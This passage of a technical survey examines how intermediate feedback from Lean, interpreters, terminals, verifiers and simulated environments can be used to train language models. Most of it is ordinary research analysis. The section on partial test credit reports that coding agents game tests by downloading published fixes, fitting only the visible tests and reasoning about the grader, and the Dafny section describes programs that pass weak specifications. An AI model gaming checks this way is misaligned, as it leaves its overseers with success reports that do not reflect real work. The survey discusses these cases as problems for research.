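- φ(T) = 1 if the whole proof passes.
- φ(T) = −0.05 if the proof fails but T comes before the first error.
- φ(T) = −0.1 if the proof fails and T is at or after the first error.

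The researchers call the last rule first-error propagation, and they justify it by saying that everything after an error builds on an invalid beginning. That isn't always true. In the failed attempt above, line 5 proves a separate goal and doesn't depend on line 4, but the rule would still give it −0.1.

The advantage of a tactic is its score minus the share of attempts in the group that passed:

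A_process = φ(T) − mean(g_1, …, g_G),

where g_i is 1 if attempt i passes and 0 otherwise. The method adds this number to the usual GRPO advantage, but only on the tactic's first token. That token usually belongs to the keyword, such as `apply` or `have`, which largely determines what the rest of the tactic does.

Suppose one of four attempts passes. The mean is 0.25, and the GRPO advantages are 1.73 for the successful attempt and −0.58 for the others, as in the earlier example. A valid tactic in a failed proof has a process advantage of −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30, so its first token gets −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88. The table gives the other cases.

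| Tactic | One of four passes: first token | One of four passes: other tokens | All four fail: first token | All four fail: other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a successful proof | 2.48 | 1.73 | – | – |
| In a failed proof, before the first error | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.05 | 0 |
| In a failed proof, at or after the first error | −0.93 | −0.58 | −0.10 | 0 |

The valid tactics in a failed proof thus get a larger penalty on their first token than they would under ordinary GRPO. This is not necessarily a mistake, because subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. The important comparison is between a tactic and the alternatives at the same point. But a valid tactic in a failed proof scores only 0.05 higher than an invalid one, while the gap between success and failure is more than 3. When some attempts succeed, almost all of the update therefore depends on whether the whole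 proof succeeded.

The tactic scores matter more when all four attempts fail, because ordinary GRPO then provides no signal. This method still penalizes invalid tactics twice as much as valid ones. The signal is weak and entirely negative, but on average it shifts the model toward tactics that Lean accepts.

Timeouts are an odd exception. If Lean has not finished checking a proof after 15 seconds, Kim and Yun stop it and set all of the proof's rewards to zero. In a group with no successes, zero is higher than the −0.05 that a valid tactic receives, so a proof that times out scores slightly better than one that fails on its last line.

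### What tactic rewards added

Kim and Yun tested the method on two provers with 7 billion parameters, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The DeepSeek model's proofs were too poor for reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned it on 500,000 additional examples. They then trained both models on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts at each. The models wrote Lean directly, without a chain of thought. Each run took less than a day on four GPUs.

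MiniF2F contains formal versions of competition problems, and ProofNet covers undergraduate mathematics. A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 sampled proofs passes.

| Model and benchmark | Samples | Before | Outcome rewards only | Outcome and tactic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 57.1% |
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
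| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek, MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9% | 55.3% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek, MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| DeepSeek, ProofNet | 64 | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The largest improvement over the starting model is 2.5 points, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F with 64 samples. Training on outcomes alone gained 1.2 points there, so the tactic rewards added 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 problems in the MiniF2F test set. Across all eight comparisons, tactic rewards added an average of 0.9 points, and the reported standard deviations are as high as 1 point. The extra feedback required almost no extra computation, since outcome training already has to run Lean on every proof.

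The researchers also varied the method with STP-Lean.

| Variant | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| Penalty of −0.5 from the first error on | 57.0% | 59.2% | 17.6% | 18.6% |
| Same penalty (−0.1) for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
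| No baseline | 56.7% | 57.4% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
| Credit on all tokens of a tactic | 56.3% | 57.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7% | 57.5% | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| Credit on the first token and the 10% most uncertain | 56.4% | 57.1% | 17.9% | 18.5% |
| Credit based on the sum of later scores | 55.3% | 57.5% | 18.1% | 18.6% |
| Outcome rewards only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |

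In the variant with equal penalties, a tactic's score depends only on whether the whole proof passed, so training makes no use of Lean's verdicts on individual tactics. This variant still does better than outcome rewards alone on MiniF2F, by 2.0 points with 32 samples and 0.8 with 64. Much of the gain on MiniF2F may therefore come from larger updates on tactic keywords rather than from information about errors. On ProofNet, distinguishing valid tactics from invalid ones added about one point.

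Kim and Yun conclude that outcome and tactic rewards complement each other, because tactic rewards alone provide no global objective. But their tactic scores already include the outcome, since every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. STP-Lean trained on tactic scores alone reached 56.8% on MiniF2F with 64 samples, about the same as before training.

First-error propagation seems to help in all four columns, by 0.7 to 1.2 points. Removing it changes the score of some tactics by only 0.05, so part of the gain could be noise. A time limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because many sound proofs took longer to check. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30, which the researchers attribute to a preference for short proofs.

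The experiment shows that exact tactic feedback can be used in training, but it is a limited test of how much such feedback could help. The provers were small and already old in 2026, and the scores used only a fraction of what Lean reports, leaving out closed goals, proved lemmas and the text of the error messages.

### Valid tactics that lead nowhere

Kim and Yun illustrate the main limit of their method with a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. It asks for all functions f from the integers to the integers such that

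f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)) for all integers a and b.

The solutions are f(z) = 0 and f(z) = 2z + c. The trained prover substituted nine pairs of numbers into the equation, such as a = 0 and b = 1, and simplified the results. It then called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which cannot reason about an unknown function. Lean reported its first error at that call, although the proof had gone wrong much earlier.

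A small change to the substitutions would have led somewhere. Setting a = 0 but leaving b general gives f(0) + 2f(b) = f(f(b)), and setting a = 1 gives f(2) + 2f(b) = f(f(b + 1)). Applying the first equation to b + 1 and comparing it with the second gives

f(b + 1) − f(b) = (f(2) − f(0)) / 2.

The right-hand side is constant, so f is linear, and the rest is routine. Lean accepts both useful and useless substitutions because the equation holds for all of them.

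Kim and Yun's formula gives the tactics before `omega` a negative advantage in any failed proof, although they write that their method doesn't penalize those tactics. The main problem is that the method gives a useful substitution the same score as a useless one.

A valid tactic can even leave a goal that can't be proved. The goal in this problem is a statement of the form "P or Q", where P says that f is zero everywhere. The tactic `left` replaces this goal with P. Lean accepts it because a proof of P would prove "P or Q". But f(z) = 2z also satisfies the equation, so P doesn't follow from it, and no sequence of tactics can finish the proof from there.

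The theory behind the tactic scores doesn't cover this case. Kim and Yun compare their scores with potential-based shaping, using the probability of completing the proof as the ideal potential. In their model, errors are the only way to fail, so this probability cannot fall before the first error. But `left` reduces it to zero without causing an error.

### Estimating what remains

A better signal would measure whether a state brings the proof closer to completion. Sampling continuations, as Math-Shepherd and VinePPO do for prose solutions, also works for proof states. Checking these continuations with Lean is far more reliable than checking them against an answer key, since a proof can't pass by reaching the right answer for the wrong reasons. But the method takes just as much compute here, and if the theorem is too hard for the model, every continuation fails.

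Another option is to train a model to predict how many tactics remain. Every finished proof supplies training labels. In the short proof above, four lines remain at the start, then three, two, one and zero. The count falls after `constructor`, even though the number of open goals rises.

These labels give only an upper limit, because a shorter proof may exist, and one powerful tactic can replace fifty simple ones. Finished proofs also contain no dead ends, so a predictor trained only on them would have no examples of states like the one after `left`.

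*Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (Ji, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model, Leibniz, to judge a proposed step against the current Lean state. Leibniz gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for logic, clarity and "alignment", or how well the step fits the available facts and the goal. Separate scores distinguish true statements from useful ones, since a correct theorem about an unrelated object could score well on logic but poorly on alignment.

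Leibniz generates a critique followed by whole-number scores, but the reward is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.4 and 4 a probability of 0.6, the reward is 0.4 · 3 + 0.6 · 4 = 3.6. This preserves differences that rounding would remove.

The training set contains only about 1,800 examples, all scored by hand by experts, and some are fluent arguments that don't prove the current goal. Leibniz's scores are meant to help choose which candidates a search checks first, while Lean still determines whether a proof is correct. Using Leibniz as a training reward would bring back the risks of other learned scorers, since a model could learn to write steps that only look relevant.

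### Checking subgoals separately

Splitting a theorem into lemmas avoids the need for a learned judge. A prover can state a lemma with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof and use Lean to check whether the main theorem would follow. It can then try to prove each lemma separately, with Lean checking each proof exactly.

Suppose a theorem needs ten lemmas, and a prover has an independent 50% chance of proving each in one attempt. It will prove all ten in a single script less than 0.1% of the time, so a proof assistant that checks only the whole script will almost always report failure. If it reported a result for each lemma, the prover could keep the ones that succeeded, five on average, and retry only the rest.

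Jana and colleagues describe an early version of this idea, Draft-Sketch-Prove, which turned an informal proof into a formal outline with gaps and used automated tools to fill them. Kim and Yun also cite DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 prover that combines reinforcement learning with splitting theorems into subgoals.

The hard part is then choosing the lemmas. Lean can confirm that the lemmas would be enough to prove the theorem, but it can't determine whether they are true until someone proves or refutes them. A false lemma can waste any number of attempts. A true lemma can also be almost as hard to prove as the original theorem, so that splitting achieves little.

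### The formalizations of 2026

Asperti and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that models still had limited ability to produce correct tactics, and they partly blamed sparse, binary feedback. Later that year, AI agents wrote the largest formal proofs in existence.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive integers when n is greater than 2. Dozens of agents, using a general-purpose research model rather than a specialized prover, worked for 11 days and generated about six billion tokens. Anthropic's timeline of the project, *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, lists 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and 13 million lines of code. Humans sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement of the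 theorem.

The finished proof contains no `sorry` and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Two independent external checkers accepted it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads another project to formalize the theorem, reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he also compiled and checked it.

The agents failed at first because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that splits large theorems into small proof obligations connected by a dependency graph (DAPLab, *Prove2Me*, 2026). The graph served as a proof state for the whole project, recording which statements had proofs and which were still open, so an agent could see what was ready to work on.

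Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. In one case, an agent had expected a lemma to take days, but another agent noticed that it depended on a theorem expected to take months. Lean couldn't have reported either problem at that point, because neither involved an invalid tactic.

Anthropic repeated the proof two months later with an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. They used a third as many tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. They used an ordinary database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished results.

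Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The agents therefore started with much of the decomposition already done, and an automated grader gave them a separate verdict on each statement they submitted. Because they had this help, this result doesn't show that they no longer needed support with intermediate states.

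The company Axiom Math took on a larger proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 100 milestones and includes the initial blueprint they gave the agents.

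Checking every step also exposed problems in the published proof. Most were minor, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which the formal proof uses a different argument. The final theorem was correct, so judging only the conclusion would not have revealed these problems.

### Feedback in use and feedback in training

These projects show that current models can write formal proofs on a very large scale when they have good access to Lean and a record of what remains. This fits Asperti and colleagues' diagnosis that limited access to the proof state is part of the problem. The first Fermat project is the best evidence, because its agents failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it. But Prove2Me also made compilation faster and existing results easier to find, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracking the state.

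The projects provide much less evidence about training. Anthropic and Axiom describe how the agents worked, but not which rewards their models had learned from. The models may have learned Lean from outcome rewards, feedback on tactics, imitation or some mixture of these. Their success shows that such models can produce formal proofs, but not whether denser rewards would have produced better models.

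Both theorems also had known proofs. Buzzard writes that the Fermat formalization follows the early literature and adds essentially nothing mathematically. The agents knew from the literature which intermediate results to aim for, which greatly reduces the risk of valid steps that lead nowhere. A prover working on an open problem has no such guide. However, Anthropic reports that Claude often writes partial Lean proofs while working on new results and seems to use them to test its ideas.

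The new proofs may also ease the shortage of formal data, which is the obvious alternative explanation for why formal proof lagged behind code. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* adds some 16 million lines of algebraic geometry. Together with the Fermat and classification proofs, the total is about 72 million lines, compared with fewer than 2.6 million in Mathlib. Much of the new code is machine-written and may be repetitive, so its value for training is uncertain. If future provers improve after training on it, it will be even harder to separate the effects of more data and better feedback.

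The difference between training and use also depends on when the model receives Lean's reports. A whole-proof prover like those of Kim and Yun learns only through the reward, so anything the reward leaves out is lost. An agent that runs Lean during its attempt can read the error messages and open goals as text and change its proof, without anyone converting them into numbers. If it calls Lean 50 times, it receives 50 reports on the proof state, even if training rewards only the last one. Its reward is still sparse, because one verdict has to cover every decision it made, including how it responded to each error.

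## What do program runs and simulated tasks reveal about intermediate states?

Most code that language models write comes without a proof, but anyone can run it. The interpreter can then show the value and type of every variable after each line, the line that raised an exception, and the result of each test.

### One bug, three kinds of feedback

The function below should return the largest fall from any price in a list to a later one.

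```python
def largest_drop(prices):
    high = prices[0]
    drop = 0
    for p in prices:
        if p > high:
            high = p
        elif high - p > drop:
            drop = high - p
            high = p
    return drop
```

A single verdict on the function is "fail". Five separate tests provide more detail.

| Input | Expected | Returned | Result | Runs line 9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 3] | 2 | 2 | Pass | Yes |
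| [1, 2, 3] | 0 | 0 | Pass | No |
| [4, 6, 1] | 5 | 5 | Pass | Yes |
| [7, 7] | 0 | 0 | Pass | No |
| [9, 6, 4] | 5 | 3 | Fail | Yes |

A full trace of the failed test shows the variables as they change.

| Lines just run | `p` | `high` | `drop` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | – | 9 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 7, first price | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 4, 5 and 7, second price | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
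| 4, 5 and 7, third price | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | Returns 3 | | |

At line 9, `high` falls from 9 to 6, although 9 is still the highest price so far. Deleting that line fixes the function. The same error occurs in two of the tests that pass, where it comes too late to affect the result.

As with the Python version of the algebra attempt, the record is exact but doesn't mark the 6 as wrong. Judging that it is wrong requires the expected results, a description of the task or a correct program. Exceptions flag errors directly, but only some of them. An empty list would raise an exception at line 2 and a list of strings would raise one at line 7, but the bug in line 9 raises none.

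### Is code more forgiving than proof?

Asperti and colleagues argue that models learn to code more easily than they learn to prove because errors in code do less damage. A program can pass some tests and fail others, many mistakes affect only a line or two, and many different programs do the same job. A proof is either valid or not, and one bad tactic can make it fail. They add that when a program fails one test, the model gets a gradient that points toward the failing component.

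The example supports the first part of this argument but not the last. If the reward is the share of tests passed, the function scores 0.8, but GRPO still spreads the credit over the whole program instead of singling out line 9.

Partial credit can also rank programs badly. A function that always returns 0 passes two of the five tests and earns 0.4 without reading the prices. The one-line program `return max(prices) - prices[-1]` passes all five and earns 1, but it returns 3 instead of 5 for [9, 4, 6]. It is further from a correct solution than the function with one extra line. Lean, by contrast, can locate an error and rejects a proof that covers only a few cases.

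Models do find such shortcuts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogs ways coding agents can pass tests without solving the task as intended, such as downloading the published fix, writing code that fits only the visible tests, and reasoning about how the grader works.

Partial credit still helps when no attempt passes every test, but finding the faulty line takes a comparison of states.

### Assigning blame to the first wrong state

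*Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) introduces EGCA, a method that compares a failing program with a correct reference solution. If the program runs but fails a test, EGCA runs both programs on the failing input and looks for the first point at which their states differ. A language model helps match the two traces, because the programs may be organized differently. EGCA then assigns the program's whole advantage to the tokens responsible for the difference and zero to the other tokens.

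On the input [9, 6, 4], `high` would still be 9 in the reference when it is 6 in the faulty function. If the function has 80 tokens and four of them are on line 9, each of those four gets 20 times the weight it would get if all 80 shared the advantage equally. When a program crashes, EGCA uses the location in the error message instead.

With a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, EGCA solved 82.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, compared with 79.0% for GRPO. On MBPP, a similar benchmark, the scores were 68.9% and 67.4%. Training took 18% longer. EGCA also adds hints from the reference solution to the prompt, which the baselines don't, so the gain may not come entirely from locating errors. But the researchers report that most of the gain disappeared when they targeted random or later parts of the program.

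The quality of the matching model matters more than the paper suggests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter matcher, EGCA scored 78.9% and 66.1%, no better than GRPO. Kumar and colleagues argue that the trained model wasn't just absorbing the matcher's knowledge, because it beat this matcher by 8.2 points on HumanEval. That is weak evidence, since the trained model had started at 78.6%, already well above the matcher's 70.7%. A better argument for their claim is that using a teacher model directly as a judge gave only 76.3%.

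### Training a model to predict program states

EGCA uses states to decide which tokens to reward. A model can also learn by predicting the same states. The interpreter supplies the correct prediction, so this training doesn't require judging whether a state is good.

Meta's *CWM* (2025) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions. Each trace alternates between the line about to run and the local variables that result, with an ellipsis for unchanged values. The training loss is ordinary next-token prediction, but the text exactly records the program's state after each step, except for global variables and effects outside the program.

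Meta tested this data on smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often the models correctly predicted a short function's output, found an input that produces a given output, and fixed real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| Training data | Output | Input | Software fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With GitHub pull requests | 44.6% | 45.8% | 18.6% |
| With execution traces as well | 73.9% | 51.5% | 18.4% |
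| With agent sessions as well | 74.5% | 54.8% | 22.1% |

Traces made the models much better at working out what a program does but no better at repairing software. The repair score rose only with the last addition, three million recorded sessions of agents working on code, which also trained the model to predict how the environment would respond. A model that predicts states perfectly would still predict `high = 6` after line 9, because the line sets `high` to that value.

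The full-size model predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states exactly on a benchmark of short functions. Writing out the trace, a formal record of the state, led to the right output 87.7% of the time. A chain of thought in ordinary language was more accurate, at 94.3%, but used more than twice as many tokens.

*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) examined where the predictions fail. The model was right every time on programs that chained five operations on numbers, lists or other non-text data, though the test had only ten programs of each type. On chains of five text operations, it was right 25% of the time. Rahmani attributes the text errors to tokenization, because the same characters can become different tokens depending on the characters around them.

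The model also failed on long sequences of variable swaps, but usually because it miscopied the next line to run. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, the model's accuracy was still 90% after 128 steps. A later project, *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), trains models to predict the state after debugger commands such as jumping to a breakpoint, so they don't have to simulate every line.

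### Predicting what the terminal will print

Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, bring prediction into reinforcement learning. They train agents that type commands into a terminal, read the output and continue. GRPO updates only the tokens of the commands. ECHO also trains the model to predict the output:

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_Env.

L_Env is the average prediction loss on the terminal's output, and λ is 0.05. The model already processes this output during training, so the extra term requires no more attempts and little more computation. It also provides a signal when every attempt in a group fails. The company Thinking Machines had suggested that an algorithm of this kind could learn more than the one bit provided by each pass/fail verdict.

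The researchers trained three models on 8,770 tasks and tested them on 100 similar tasks and on the harder TerminalBench-2.0.

| Starting model | Similar tasks, GRPO | Similar tasks, ECHO | TerminalBench-2.0, GRPO | TerminalBench-2.0, ECHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 63.7% | 2.70% | 5.17% |
| Qwen3-8B after expert demonstrations | 63.5% | 73.1% | 7.64% | 7.87% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 65.0% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

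The doubled scores on TerminalBench-2.0 come from small counts. Qwen3-8B went from 12 successes to 23 in 445 attempts (five at each of 89 tasks), and the model with expert demonstrations gained only one success. The results on similar tasks are better evidence because all three models improved by 5 to 10 points.

ECHO models also got much better at predicting the terminal's responses to another model's commands, while GRPO barely changed this ability. However, learning to predict can interfere with learning the task. At λ = 0.1, performance stalled or fell, and at 0.2, some runs collapsed into attempts that produced predictable but useless output.

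Shrivastava and colleagues then turned off the reward and trained their best 8-billion-parameter model only to predict output. Its success rate rose by up to 10 points on Python scripting tasks but fell by 3.9 points on a benchmark of broader terminal work. They suspect this is because Python's error messages relate more directly to the agent's last action. For this test they kept only attempts with valid commands, which is a simple form of checking.

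### Checking every run at once

Program verifiers check a program for all inputs instead of a sample. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes annotations. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that `requires` states what must hold for the inputs, `ensures` what the result must satisfy, and `invariant` what must remain true on every pass through a loop. Dafny turns these annotations into logical conditions and passes them to an automatic solver.

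An invariant for `largest_drop` could state that `high` is at least as large as each of the first i prices, where i counts the prices processed so far:

```dafny
invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> high >= prices[k]
```

Dafny would reject the faulty loop because line 9 can break this condition, even if no test revealed the bug. The invariant is a machine-checkable statement about the semantic state, much like a `have` line in Lean. However, someone has to write it, and the verifier may still fail to verify a correct program that lacks a helpful annotation. Verus does a similar job for Rust, as does Nagini for Python. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), there is still little work on reinforcement learning with such verifiers.

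In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Dafny tasks. The model received a small reward if its program compiled and the full reward if the program verified. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but many specifications were too weak. Dafny correctly accepted a program that returned 0, because the specification required only that the result not be negative. It also correctly accepted a program that called a function in the specification that computed the answer.

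Tests could expose the first problem, an incomplete specification, such as one that allows 0 as well as the right answer, 5. *SpecRL* uses completeness tests as a reward when training models to write specifications.

Tan instead had a language model rate the tasks, and kept 1,149 of 2,334. A 30-billion-parameter model had up to four attempts at each task, and was shown Dafny's error messages after each failure. The reward for success on attempt t was 0.75^(t−1), so earlier success was worth more. After training, the model verified 31.1% of held-out tasks within four attempts, up from 5.4%. The 9.7% given as the starting point in the thesis's abstract is the final reward of the smaller model with a single attempt. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the error messages.

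### Hindsight in simulated tasks

A simulated household or shop responds to every action but usually doesn't score it. *AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns these responses into feedback on the steps of failed attempts. After an attempt ends, the model recomputes the probability of each token it wrote, with the environment's response to that step added to the context. If the agent tried to pick up a mug and the response was "Nothing happens", the model should now give that command a lower probability. For steps that another language model identifies as serious errors, the context also includes a hint about what the agent should have done.

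Let δ be the change in a token's log-probability. In a failed attempt, the token's advantage becomes

Ã = A · [(1 − λ) + λ · w], where w = e^(−δ), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2.

If the probability of a token drops from 0.5 to 0.1, e^(−δ) is 5, which the limit reduces to 1.2. Since λ starts at 0.5, the penalty on the token grows by 10%. This is the largest change the method allows, and it shrinks to zero with λ during training. If every attempt in a group fails, A is zero and AHEAD leaves it at zero. DM-PRM avoids this by adding its step credit to the advantage.

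With a 7-billion-parameter model, AHEAD succeeded on 94.5% of household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 81.2% for GRPO, and on 83.6% of shopping tasks in WebShop, compared with 72.6%. Jin and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup may explain part of AHEAD's gains over GRPO. On WebShop, AHEAD's lead over the best competing method was one task out of 128. On questions that require searching for information, AHEAD averaged 48.5%, slightly behind two other methods at 49.0%.

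### Facts as states

Search agents have a natural intermediate state, the set of facts they have found. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) makes this state explicit in FactAgent, an agent that can search, record facts from the results, or answer. At each step, FactAgent sees only the question, the recorded facts and the latest search result.

The training method groups facts that mean the same thing, such as "A was born in B" and "A originates from B". It does so by comparing their numerical representations and then applying rules about negation, numbers and relations. This is a practical version of the map φ from texts to semantic states. If N attempts at a question contain a fact from group C, and S of those succeed, the utility of C is

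V(C) = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − (success rate of all attempts).

The added constants keep a single lucky success from counting as certainty. Suppose four of eight attempts succeed, and those four and one failed attempt all find the same fact. The fact's utility is 4.5/6 − 0.5 = 0.25. The method adds up the utilities of the recorded facts, limits the total to between −1 and 1, and rewards each change in the result. A paraphrase of a known fact earns nothing. The search that found a fact gets 20% of the credit, and the step that recorded it gets the rest.

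Utility measures correlation with success, which can be misleading:

- A fact that all eight attempts find has a utility of 4.5/9 − 0.5 = 0, even if the answer depends on it.
- An irrelevant fact that appears in only one attempt, which happens to succeed, has a utility of 1.5/2 − 0.5 = 0.25, as much as the useful fact above.
- If every attempt fails, a fact found once has a utility of 0.5/2 − 0 = 0.25, so the formula rewards recording facts that led nowhere.

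The paper also presents the reward as leaving the best policy unchanged, but that guarantee requires the total to return to zero at the end of an attempt, and it doesn't.

FactAgent with 7 billion parameters gave exactly the right answer to 51.2% of questions on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.0% for the best competitor. Without the step rewards it scored 40.5%, and most of the drop was on questions that require combining several facts. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of step rewards, because Search-R1, an agent trained with outcome rewards and no fact store, scored 43.2%. Step rewards seem especially important for teaching the agent to use its fact store. The share of relevant facts it recorded rose during training with step rewards but showed no clear improvement without them.

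*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) uses a newer method to test whether the agent needed to search. The model draws 32 conclusions from what it knew just before a search, and these are used to estimate whether it could already have worked out the relevant fact.

### What each environment certifies

| Source of feedback | What it certifies | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| One test | The output for one input | Other inputs, and the method used |
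| Execution trace | The values after each line for one input | Whether those values are right |
| Terminal | What a command printed | Effects that it didn't print, and whether the command was useful |
| Program verifier | That the program meets its specification for every allowed input | Whether the specification captures the task |
| Simulated household or shop | What each action changed, and whether the task succeeded | Which actions mattered |
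| Search with an answer key | Whether the final answer matches | Whether the recorded facts are true and relevant |

These guarantees also depend on a program computing the response. Huang and colleagues describe environments in which a language model makes up the results of tool calls to save money, which makes the environments somewhat less realistic. An agent trained there may learn from states that no real tool would produce. A common compromise is to run the tools on a saved copy of a real database.

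## Can reasoning in ordinary language be checked formally?

Unlike a terminal command, a sentence in a chain of thought produces no feedback. To be checked exactly, it has to be in a form that a program can evaluate. Either the model learns to write in that form, or another model translates its prose afterward.

### A formal summary for a prover

Chen, Zhou and Zhang first asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Lean proofs along with its prose. Few of the proofs compiled, and most of those that did consisted of a single general-purpose tactic with little connection to the prose. In their method, PRoSFI, the model instead states only the conclusion of each step, and a prover searches for the proof.

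The problems come from ProverQA, a collection of synthetic logic puzzles. The prompt gives each premise in English and in Lean's notation. One puzzle includes these premises:

- h1: If Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains community respect.
- h3: Hattie has moral courage.
- h4: Everyone who has moral courage stands up for their principles.

The model must decide whether "Hattie does not gain community respect" is true or false. It reasons in prose, then writes a list with one entry per inference.

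| Entry | Depends on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | h3, h4 | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| Answer: false | h1, s1 | It is not the case that Hattie does not gain respect |

The actual conclusions are formulas. An entry may depend on at most four statements, which keeps the inferences small. A program turns each entry into a separate problem, such as deriving s1 from h3 and h4, and passes it to the prover.

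The whole attempt then gets one reward: 1 if the answer is right and the prover verifies every entry, 0.3 if only the answer is right, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. If four attempts receive 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, their GRPO advantages are 1.68, −0.37, −0.37 and −0.95. Training therefore discourages a right answer with an unverified step, but only if another attempt in the group passes every check. If 0.3 is the highest reward in the group, attempts with a right answer and an unverified step get a positive advantage.

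The researchers trained the model on 769 problems. They tested it on 64 hard problems from the same source and on 128 harder ones. In the table, a solution is sound if its answer is correct and the language model GPT-OSS-120B found no invalid step.

| Reward | Hard, correct | Hard, sound | Harder, correct | Harder, sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Answer and full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
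| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model answered 46% of the hard problems correctly and gave sound solutions to 9%. Training that rewarded only correct answers doubled the number of correct answers but left most of the reasoning invalid. In one case, the model reasoned from "community-oriented" to "not self-centered" to "selfless", which sounds reasonable but doesn't follow from the premises.

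Chen and colleagues checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand. They found the judge accurate for answer-only training and slightly too strict for PRoSFI, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the difference. PRoSFI also worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. On puzzles with eight characters, one more than in training, correct answers rose from 94.3% to 97.4% and sound solutions from 47.9% to 80.9%.

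The prover checks only the list, so it won't detect an error in the preceding prose if the list leaves that error out. The experiment also avoids much of the translation problem by supplying the premises in formal notation.

### Claims in a fixed format

Verifiable process supervision (VPS) checks reasoning without a prover. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned models on 10,000 synthetic chess analyses that follow a template. For each candidate move, the template covers whether the move captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue, and how likely the player is to win. During reinforcement learning, a program finds these claims by their fixed wording and checks them against the rules of chess or stored evaluations from Stockfish, a strong chess engine.

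Numerical claims can receive partial credit. A claimed win rate scores 1 if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a difference of 10 points. If Stockfish's figure is 87% and the model writes 84%, the claim scores 1 − (3 − 0.1)/(10 − 0.1) ≈ 0.71. A separate check tests whether the model chose the move with the highest win rate in its own analysis.

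The total reward is

R = R_format + R_answer + λ Σ_k w_k r_k,

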